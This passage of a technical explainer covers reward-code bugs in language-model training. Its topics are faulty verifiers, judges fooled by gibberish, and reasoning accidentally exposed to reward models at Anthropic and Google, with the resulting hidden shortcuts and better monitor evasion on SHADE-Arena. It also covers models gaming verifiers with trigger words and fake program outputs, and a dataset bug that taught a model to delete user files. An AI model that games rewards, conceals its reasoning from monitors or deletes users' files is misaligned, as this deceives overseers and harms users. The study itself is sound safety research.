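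Xin's results match this arithmetic exactly. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers to references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 at or above it. Its overall acceptance rate of 16.0% therefore depends on the mix of small and large numbers in the test. The other three verifiers rejected every off-by-one answer. The cascade's last step, algebra, would have found the difference of 1 in the accepted answers, but it didn't run because the numerical comparison had already accepted them.

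Some tolerance is useful. If the reference is 600/7 (85.714285…), a model may reasonably write 85.71, and the cascade accepts it. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of another mathematics grader, gives a default relative tolerance of 1 in a billion. With that tolerance, an answer that is off by one passes only if the reference is about a billion or more, but a purely numerical comparison would reject 85.71. A looser tolerance is a problem for whole numbers, because a count of 10,001 arrangements is wrong if there are 10,000. A better rule would compare whole numbers exactly and keep the tolerance for decimals.

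It is hard to call this a slip. Xin describes the cascade as comparing numbers "with relative tolerance 10⁻⁴", and the code does that. Judged by this description, the code correctly implements a poor choice of tolerance. The fault counts as a reward bug only if the stated rule is vaguer, such as "reward correct answers". If a programmer had meant to type 1e-9 and typed 1e-4 instead, the code would give the same verdict on every answer, but the error would be a slip under either description.

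### Error rates on answers that models actually write

Testing a verifier on rewritten answers can show that it fails, but doesn't measure how often it fails in practice. Xin notes that models do not produce the different forms at equal rates, yet she calls her measurements a lower bound on the false-negative rates of around 38% that others have reported for real outputs. That does not follow, because the rewrites may include forms that models rarely write, and the plain-expression configuration rejected 46% of the rewrites, which is more than 38%.

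*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on real responses to questions from four mathematics datasets and one broader collection that includes physics and finance. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives each verifier's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, for responses from a strong reasoning model with 32 billion weights.

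| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (broader) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Verl's checker mainly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. All three do much worse on the broader questions, where answers come in more varied forms. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve harder questions whose answers are more complicated to write. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° when the reference was π/4, and another gave n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference used the binomial notation for "n choose 4".

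These verifiers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was 98% or higher on every dataset. However, precision looks better when most of the answers being checked are correct. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a verifier has 95% recall and 99% precision. The verifier accepts 760 correct answers and about 8 of the 200 wrong ones, or 4%.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only responses that a common rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had marked wrong. They collected 226,000 of these, all with a boxed answer, and had two language models review each one. The team counted a false negative when both models judged the response correct, which happened for 87,000 responses, or 38.5%. A manual check of 200 of these false negatives found one mistake.

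The abstract of *TinyV* wrongly describes this figure as a share of all the model's responses, when it is a share of the rejected ones. The difference is large. If a checker accepts 80 correct answers and rejects 20 answers, of which 8 are correct, then 40% of its rejections are wrong, but it has rejected only 8 of 88 correct answers, or 9%. Xu and colleagues also found that, during training on 5,000 difficult questions, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all responses on average.

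Most of the rejected answers differed from the reference in wording, formatting or notation. For example, one reference was "Any odd number of participants", and the model answered "odd". But some of Xu and colleagues' printed examples of correct answers are doubtful. In one, the reference lists the numbers from 10 to 14 and from −2 to 2, and the model's answer leaves out the 10, so the checker was right to reject it. Another example equates 1.3% with 1.27%, but whether they are equivalent depends on how much precision the question asked for. Testing by rewrites avoids such errors because it doesn't rely on a judge.

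### Using a model as the checker

A language model can recognize that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for that conversion, so developers also use models as verifiers. Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid in which a model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. On Skywork-OR1, adding a small reasoning model to Math-Verify raised recall (the share of correct answers accepted) from 87.7% to 90.3%, but lowered precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 98.8% to 95.4%.

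Model-based verifiers can accept text that doesn't answer the question at all. Huang and colleagues took 471 questions and replaced the answers with text such as a single "{", gibberish, or a sentence assuring the verifier that the answer was right. One small model trained for mathematics accepted 44.4% of the answers made of empty symbols and 77.9% of those that offered only an explanation. A verifier named xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of any type shown in the main results. The researchers suggest that misleading text has more chances to influence the verdict when a verifier writes out its reasoning.

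These errors depend on features of the answer, so a model in training could learn to produce the features that trigger them. A checker can make these errors even if it performs well on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier on labelled examples, which improved its accuracy on real responses but raised its acceptance rate for misleading opening phrases from 21.7% to 35.0%.

However, a verifier's type doesn't determine whether it errs more by accepting wrong answers or by refusing correct ones. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a language model checking answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and refused 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and refused 10.4% of correct ones. But one model-based scorer accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and refused 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude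 that the direction of error depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on its type.

A verifier's error rate measured before training may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### Errors that need no coding mistake

A perfect comparison still gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the answer key for the broken-egg problem has 8 instead of 7. The verifier extracts the model's 7, compares it with 8 and rejects it. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, contain errors. Reviewers found errors in 62% of a sample from one collection of questions about databases.

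For programming tasks, the verifier usually runs the model's code on a set of examples, called unit tests, and rewards it if every output is right. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use only [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9], a program that returns the last number passes, even though the code that runs the tests has no mistake. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that such a test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time, so its errors differ from the random noise that many theoretical studies assume.

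Adding tests exposes many of these programs, although the extra tests can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, another set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of the disputed programs were wrong. Of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

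## Reward code that reads or scores the wrong text

A verifier can apply the right rule correctly and still return the wrong reward if the surrounding code passes it the wrong text. Testing the verifier alone, as Xin's audit did by giving it answers directly, will not reveal this bug, because the mistake is in the code that selects the verifier's input during training.

In the best-documented cases, the wrong text was the model's reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer that the user gets. A training program may store both as one string with a marker between them, and it then has to send only the text after the marker to the scorer. If a programmer forgets that step, or the code looks for a marker that a newer model doesn't use, the scorer also receives the reasoning.

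### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

Developers want to use a model's reasoning as evidence of what it is doing. In one experiment, OpenAI gave a model partly written software and told it to make all the unit tests pass. A monitor that could see the model's reasoning, actions and outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the model found two tricks that affected nearly all of its training environments, the tasks it practised and was scored on.

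Penalising reasoning that mentions a trick could make this evidence unreliable, because a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the trick or by not mentioning it. Suppose a trick always earns a reward of 1, honest work earns that reward 30% of the time, and mentioning the trick reduces the reward by 0.5. The model then averages 0.3 for honest work, 0.5 for cheating openly and 1 for cheating without mentioning it, so training favours the last of these.

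### Exposed reasoning in Anthropic's training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) discloses such a bug in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. An error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes came from environments for operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

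The 8% counts episodes with exposed reasoning, but the reward did not necessarily change in all of them. For example, a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total would ignore the reasoning. In some cases, though, the reasoning reached a preference model, a learned scorer like OpenAI's reward model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning.

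Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. It thought the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to work through a task without writing down its reasoning and to keep a secret while reasoning. The model did as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so its wording apparently did not carry hidden information. In SHADE-Arena, however, where a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

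Anthropic published new estimates in its August 2026 Risk Report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes figures for six models in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), from 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than the 8% in April, perhaps because the August estimates cover only exposed episodes that Anthropic then trained on. The company also admitted that it had more than once believed it had removed almost all the leaks and then found more. A news story on the trading platform Webull reports that Anthropic regards 2.7%, its figure for the newer models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as a lower bound. New controls are supposed to bring the share below 0.1%.

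By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic had also come to believe that the leaks had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, as the SHADE-Arena result suggested, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The rise on SHADE-Arena is weak evidence by itself, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, and a more capable model might be better at concealment without any bug.

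### How most rewards can look normal

Many rewards in an affected run can still be correct. Suppose the checker for the broken-egg problem takes the last number in the text it receives. If it receives only the answer, "The answer is 7", it reads 7 and awards 10 points. If it receives the reasoning followed by the answer, it still reads 7 and awards 10, and a final answer of 8 still gets 0. The reward changes only for unusual outputs, such as one that stops partway through the reasoning.

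A preference model is more likely to react to the extra text, but the change can be small. Suppose that a model answers one question eight times, all eight answers are equally good, and each should score 0.8. In two cases the reasoning admits to a shortcut, and the preference model, which should never have received it, gives those two 0.7. The mean is then 0.775 and the standard deviation about 0.043. Under GRPO, the advantages are:

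Two answers with an admission: (0.7 − 0.775) / 0.043 ≈ −1.73

Six answers without one: (0.8 − 0.775) / 0.043 ≈ +0.58

With the correct input, all eight advantages would have been zero. The bug trains the model against admitting shortcuts as strongly as if those two answers had been wrong and the other six right. Yet if 8% of a run's episodes were like this and the rest were normal, the average reward would fall by 0.002, too little to notice on a chart. Other learning algorithms may magnify small differences less.

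Anthropic's safeguards could miss the error because an episode with exposed reasoning need not contain any cheating. The model can do an ordinary task properly and get a plausible score for it. Anthropic screened environments before training for ways to earn reward by cheating and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its reward. It also monitored episodes during training, and in a test a key part of that monitoring system caught about 90% of a set of realistic cheats.

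### Pressure on reasoning in a Google run

Google analysed an existing small training run, not part of any production model, to measure how a model changed when training put pressure on its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this analysis, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. A bug that exposed the reasoning in the same way should have a similar effect, since the model learns from the reward whether or not anyone meant the reward to depend on the reasoning.

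Over the course of training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is the fall in telltale words, not in the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 89 would be open and 11 silent. If shortcuts then increased in line with the suspicious features, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 open and 46 silent. Open shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. The model presumably also used fewer telltale words when it did mention a shortcut. Anyone who tracked only those words would have concluded that cheating had more than halved.

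Direct pressure on the reasoning may not be the whole explanation. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety, report in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) that in toy environments, penalizing a model for admitting in its final output that it had cheated was enough to make it stop mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too. Google has some evidence that this was not the main cause in its own run. In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. If both runs scored the output in the same way, this single comparison suggests that the main cause was exposing the reasoning to the scorer.

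### Redwood Research's criticism and two checks

After Anthropic's disclosure, the AI safety organization Redwood Research criticized its processes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The April error was at least the second of its kind. An earlier one had exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after that error. Claude Opus 4 had a similar exposure, but it seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning out of the reward, so the code may not have broken any settled rule.

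Redwood speculates that many teams at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make this mistake, and that nobody was responsible for preventing it. It worries more that a company that cannot ensure its training goes as planned will produce safety assessments that nobody can trust. Redwood concedes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on readable reasoning, and it does not treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work.

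Redwood's first check is to have a person read about 100 randomly chosen reward inputs, exactly as the reward function or reward model received them. The check is more likely to catch common bugs than rare ones. If a share p of inputs contains exposed reasoning, a sample of 100 has a 1 − (1 − p)^100 chance of including at least one such input.

| Model and estimate | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 inputs include one |
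|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 8% | 99.98% |
| Mythos Preview, August | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, August | 2.7% | 94% |
| Opus 4.7, August | 1.4% | 76% |
| Opus 4.8, August | 0.27% | 24% |
| Opus 4.6, August | 0.2% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6, earlier error | under 0.01% | under 1% |

The check would almost certainly have exposed the bug in Mythos Preview if the reader knew that reasoning should not be there. It is much less likely to catch the rarer leaks. At Anthropic's target of 0.1%, someone would have to read about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding a leak. Redwood notes that an early sample may not represent all the environments, and suggests checking especially influential parts of training, such as the end, more closely.

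The second check can run automatically on far more episodes. A program takes a stored episode, changes only the reasoning, and computes the reward again. If the reward code uses only the answer, the reward should stay the same. As with Xin's rewritten answers, nobody has to judge whether the answer is correct. A preference model may give slightly different scores to identical text, so the program should first score the unchanged episode several times, then check whether changing the reasoning shifts the reward by more than that variation.

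Rewording the reasoning in the egg problem would not reveal a leak, because the last number would still be 7 and the reward would stay the same even if the checker received all the reasoning. An edit that adds something the scorer would mark differently, such as an admission of cheating, is more likely to reveal one. For the egg checker, the program could also delete the final answer and test whether a number in the reasoning still earns points.

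Redwood estimates that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch faulty environments should have taken a couple of person-weeks. That seems like little work for a company of Anthropic's size, but the estimate comes from outsiders who did not know how the company's training code was organized.

Fixing the bug might not make the reasoning much more informative. Redwood's post includes a guess that training pressure is largely why Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main source of that pressure. Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the output, where the reward properly applies, and habits learned there may carry over. A reader of the post wondered whether Mythos Preview controls its reasoning differently in software engineering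 than in the three affected groups of tasks. Comparing them could help separate the bug's effect from that of general training pressure, without retraining the model.

### Training on misbehaviour by mistake

The August report also describes a data bug that made a model learn from the wrong text during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward and trains a model to reproduce example conversations. Each assistant turn can have a weight, where 1 means the model should learn to write that turn and 0 means it should only read it as context.

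Anthropic wanted to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour, so it prepared conversations in which the assistant had already misbehaved. For example, the assistant might delete a user's files in one turn and admit it in the next. The first turn should have had a training weight of 0, but a bug in the code that built the dataset gave every assistant turn a weight of 1, so the model learned to delete the files as well as to admit it.

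Because of this mistake, when testers began a response with harmful text, the model went along with it about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point in training. It also did worse on tests of harmlessness and of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Correcting the weights largely fixed the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted from a point before the model had trained on the dataset, and that run produced Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

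## What a faulty reward does to the model being trained

Bugs in parsers, tests and reward inputs all give some of the model's answers the wrong reward. Some training runs suffer little harm from many such errors, while others fail because of a few. The outcome depends largely on whether the model can learn to cause the errors.

Reward errors are random if every correct answer has the same chance of being rejected and every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. They are systematic if those chances depend on something in the question or the answer, such as a keyword or a period at the end.

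### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model trained with GRPO, the method that compares answers to the same question, gives eight answers, and three are correct. With a sound verifier, the rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484, so the advantages are:

Correct answers: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29

Wrong answers: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

If a bug flips the verifier, the mean becomes 0.625 and the standard deviation stays the same. The correct answers now get −1.29 and the wrong ones +0.77, so the update is as strong as before but in the opposite direction.

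A bug that halves every reward doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, because it halves both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation. Adding 5 to every reward has no effect either. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so halving the rewards would halve the advantages and slow the learning. When the reward includes a KL penalty, as OpenAI's did in 2019, halving the score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty.

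An error on a single answer also changes the advantages of the other seven. If the verifier accepts one of the five wrong answers, four answers have a reward of 1, and all four get an advantage of +1. If it instead rejects one of the three correct answers, the advantages of the other two rise to +1.73, and the rejected one gets −0.58, the same as the wrong answers.

### Random errors and the factor J

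Over many answers, random errors average out to a simple formula. Let a be the false-positive rate, as a share of wrong answers, and b the false-negative rate, as a share of correct ones. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a correct answer earns 1 − b. If r* is the correct reward, 1 or 0, one expression covers both cases:

Expected delivered reward = a + (1 − a − b) r*

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, for example, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.1 and correct ones 0.7. The first term, a, is the same for every answer, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. That leaves the factor J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. In the example, J is 0.6, the difference between the two averages.

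J is 1 for a perfect verifier and −1 for a complete sign flip, where a and b are both 1. It is 0 for a verifier that decides by coin toss, accepts everything, or rejects everything. As long as J is positive, a correct answer has a higher expected reward than a wrong one, so the errors don't change the best policy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how fast the model should learn. In the simplest version of their theory, p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, and it changes at the rate

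dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. While the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, every factor after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. They eventually disappear if J is positive and replace the right answers if J is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. The theory therefore predicts that random errors affect how fast the model learns but not the final result, as long as J stays positive.

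To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 10,239 Python programming problems. The model wrote eight programs per problem. The researchers ran unit tests on each program and then changed the verdicts at random. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

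| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. A verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write answers too long to finish. The training software scores these as 0, which could lower J further.

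The other half of the prediction, that all runs with a positive J end at the same accuracy, is unresolved. The noisy runs had lower accuracy when training stopped, and 1,410 updates are too few to show whether they would have caught up. According to the theory, a KL penalty would prevent them from catching up, because training then settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the original model, and noise weakens the push.

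The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, which J alone can't explain. Rad and colleagues say the better result with false negatives fits their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress without false negatives, the opposite of what happened. The start of training explains the difference better. With only false positives, about 74% of the model's first programs would earn a reward, but only about one in six of those would be correct. With only false negatives, about 4% would earn a reward, all of them correct.

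### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model could still learn when many of its rewards were wrong. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward for every answer to a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without any flips. At 50% (J = 0), training collapsed.

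They think that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does less damage than one would expect. To test this, they stopped checking answers and gave 0.025 points for each of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that". The model's score still rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, before it began to recheck its reasoning so many times that it ran out of space for a final answer. Stock phrases can hardly have taught it mathematics, so the starting score must greatly understate what it could already do.

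Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model that also learned less with correct rewards, tolerated much less noise. Its MATH-500 score fell to 0 when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

The way errors are spread within a group also matters, though researchers disagree about which pattern does more harm. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to do little harm. But Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Plesner's team in which flipping 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2.

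Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They put wrong answers in the answer key and left the verifier unchanged. The wrong answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model they then trained. An earlier team had compiled the dataset as entirely incorrect, but Zhu and Kang checked it with stronger models and by hand, and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the "wrong" answers were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the equivalence checker had missed a match.

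When every remaining answer in the key was wrong, the trained model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on a correct key. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting something in a box. Yet its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with the correct key, because the wrong answers were mistakes the model already tended to make. When the answers were replaced with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model did even worse and ended below its starting accuracy.

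They found similar damage from human errors. They took 600 questions from a collection about databases and corrected the 62% that had faulty reference answers. Models trained on the original 600 scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected set. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not reliably help.

The two results conflict less than the papers' wording suggests. Zhu and Kang report that their models lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half of the answer key was wrong. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, and they called this robust because the model had still gained 67 points overall. Zhu and Kang called a similar loss destructive because they compared their models with ones trained on clean data. They also describe the earlier work as successful learning from random rewards, although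 training in that work failed once the rewards became fully random.

A flipped question rewards every wrong answer to it, and these may have little in common, whereas a wrong key rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up. If the model already tends to make that mistake, training makes the mistake more likely. Zhu and Kang found that the model trained on the wrong key solved fewer problems than the untrained one when each had several attempts per problem.

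### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

In these experiments, the model could not learn a general trick for earning undeserved rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifiers that make such tricks possible. They used sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check these exactly. They then introduced one kind of error at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier.

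Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each update used 64 new problems and four answers to each. Some of the errors planted in the verifier were random. Others made it reject correct answers that contained `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, or accept any answer within 10% of the correct one. In two further settings, the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly" or "python", whether the answer was right or wrong. The table gives the share of new problems that each model answered correctly on a single attempt after training.

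| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Refuses 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Refuses correct answers with `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
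| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the model learns more slowly but eventually reaches about the same accuracy. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, OLMo was still 13.5 points short after 500 updates, so calling that result a delay is generous. The term fits the `\[` error better, because the models stopped writing `\[`, after which the verifier graded them correctly and they learned as usual.

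This also worked in an extreme case, where the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its responses with repetitive English words, which kept the language detector from identifying them as English. Both models then learned arithmetic.

A parser that rejects answers followed by a period should therefore do limited damage, provided that the model sometimes omits the period and can learn to always do so. The model can't work around a parser that rejects every answer to one type of question. If a verifier can't read sets, for example, all answers to questions about sets get 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

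With the 10% tolerance, accuracy rose and then plateaued. By about the 50th update, the models had learned to get close enough that the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Once all four answers to a problem earn a 1, the reward does not push the model to become exact.

### Why "Certainly" stalls learning and "python" destroys it

The two words seem equally irrelevant to arithmetic, and a model could in principle add either one to an otherwise normal answer. The models did roughly this with "Certainly", opening with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then mostly doing the working properly. As the word spread, more and more groups consisted entirely of rewarded answers, and learning stopped at the accuracy the models had reached by then.

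With "python", the models learned to respond with a short program for the sum and then an output block, as if the program had run. They could not run it, so the number in the block was arbitrary. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, one response gave −33.054.

The verifier still rewarded correct answers without code. But early in training, an ordinary attempt was right only about a fifth of the time, whereas a response with "python" in it earned the reward every time. Training therefore made fake programs more common until they replaced the arithmetic. By then every response earned a 1, so the reward gave no incentive to return to arithmetic.

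Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose that in the earlier group of eight answers, "Certainly" appears in two correct answers and one wrong one. Its conditional advantage is (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77) / 3, or about +0.60. If "python" appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.77. Rewarding "Certainly" therefore promotes some correct working along with the mistakes, while rewarding "python" promotes only mistakes.

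How often the model uses the trigger before training matters too. The researchers ran about 60 more training runs with OLMo, each with a different sequence of three tokens as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
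| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage but led to very different results. "Let me verify", the rarer phrase, faded as the model learned to answer correctly without it, so the bug had almost no effect. The more common phrase, "reason step by", came to dominate the model's outputs, and the model ended up repeating its instructions, which contain the phrase, instead of solving the problem.

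### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

An exploitable error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. The error can be very rare at the start of training. If only a few wrong answers contain "python", the verifier is almost perfect and J is close to 1. By the end, every response contains the word, the verifier accepts every wrong answer, and J is 0. With the verifier that refused English, J started near 0 and rose as the models learned to get around the error. Choosing the verifier with the higher initial J would therefore have meant choosing the one that destroyed the model.

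Egashira and colleagues also showed this by making a verifier more accurate. They removed half of the tolerance around the correct answer, so the verifier accepted errors only above the correct value or only below it. At the start of training, this can only reduce the number of wrong answers accepted. Yet both models, especially OLMo, ended up worse than with the full tolerance, apparently because training now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

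The same bug can be harmless to another model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. The effect also depends on how often the trigger works. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it.

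A correct verifier can fix some runs even if developers can use it only occasionally. Using one for every tenth update largely fixed the plateaus. The researchers had to use it for every second update to prevent the collapse with "python". In both cases, the models often kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

Natural verifier errors can be just as damaging, but many are not. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge was a language model that could be fooled by empty openings. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, Zhang trained a model with weak unit tests that accepted some wrong programs. Its training reward was 8.37 points higher than with stricter tests, but its accuracy on new problems barely changed. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the model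 had made the same mistakes before training, and rewarding them did not make it noticeably worse.

### Higher scores from random rewards

If a faulty reward can do so little harm, good results are weak evidence that the reward code works. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

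| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 points |

A developer whose verifier gave rewards at random would have seen the score rise by 21 points, and might well have concluded that the reward code was fine. The same rewards produced little improvement in most other model families. The OLMo2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and some Llama models got worse.

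Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusual in that it often reasons in Python without running the code. A similar habit ruined the arithmetic models, but here responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. During training, the share of responses with code rose from 65% to 90% or more, even when the reward was random. In Egashira and colleagues' terms, code had a negative conditional advantage in their arithmetic task and presumably a positive one here.

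The switch to code can't account for the whole 21.4-point gain. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had both stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added less than 12. The rest must have come from higher accuracy with code, without it, or both.

A random reward can also favour code, even though its J is zero. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace this bias to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%, and beyond that point a reward no longer raises the probability, but a penalty still lowers it. A token that starts at 90% can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to rise to 108%. The rule therefore blocks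 some of the rewards for rare tokens and none of those for common ones, so random rewards and penalties don't cancel out as they otherwise would, and the model does more of what it already did most.

Other researchers suspect that the scores are misleading. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen benchmark problems in its original training. It adds that Qwen's starting accuracy was probably underestimated, because the standard prompt format made the model perform much worse before the reward training. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning the format. A similar test on a version already trained to follow instructions produced only marginal gains.

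Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agrees that clipping makes the model more confident under random rewards, but finds that confidence alone does not improve its answers. Chen also argues that random rewards can help without contamination, because the paper's training data are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math.

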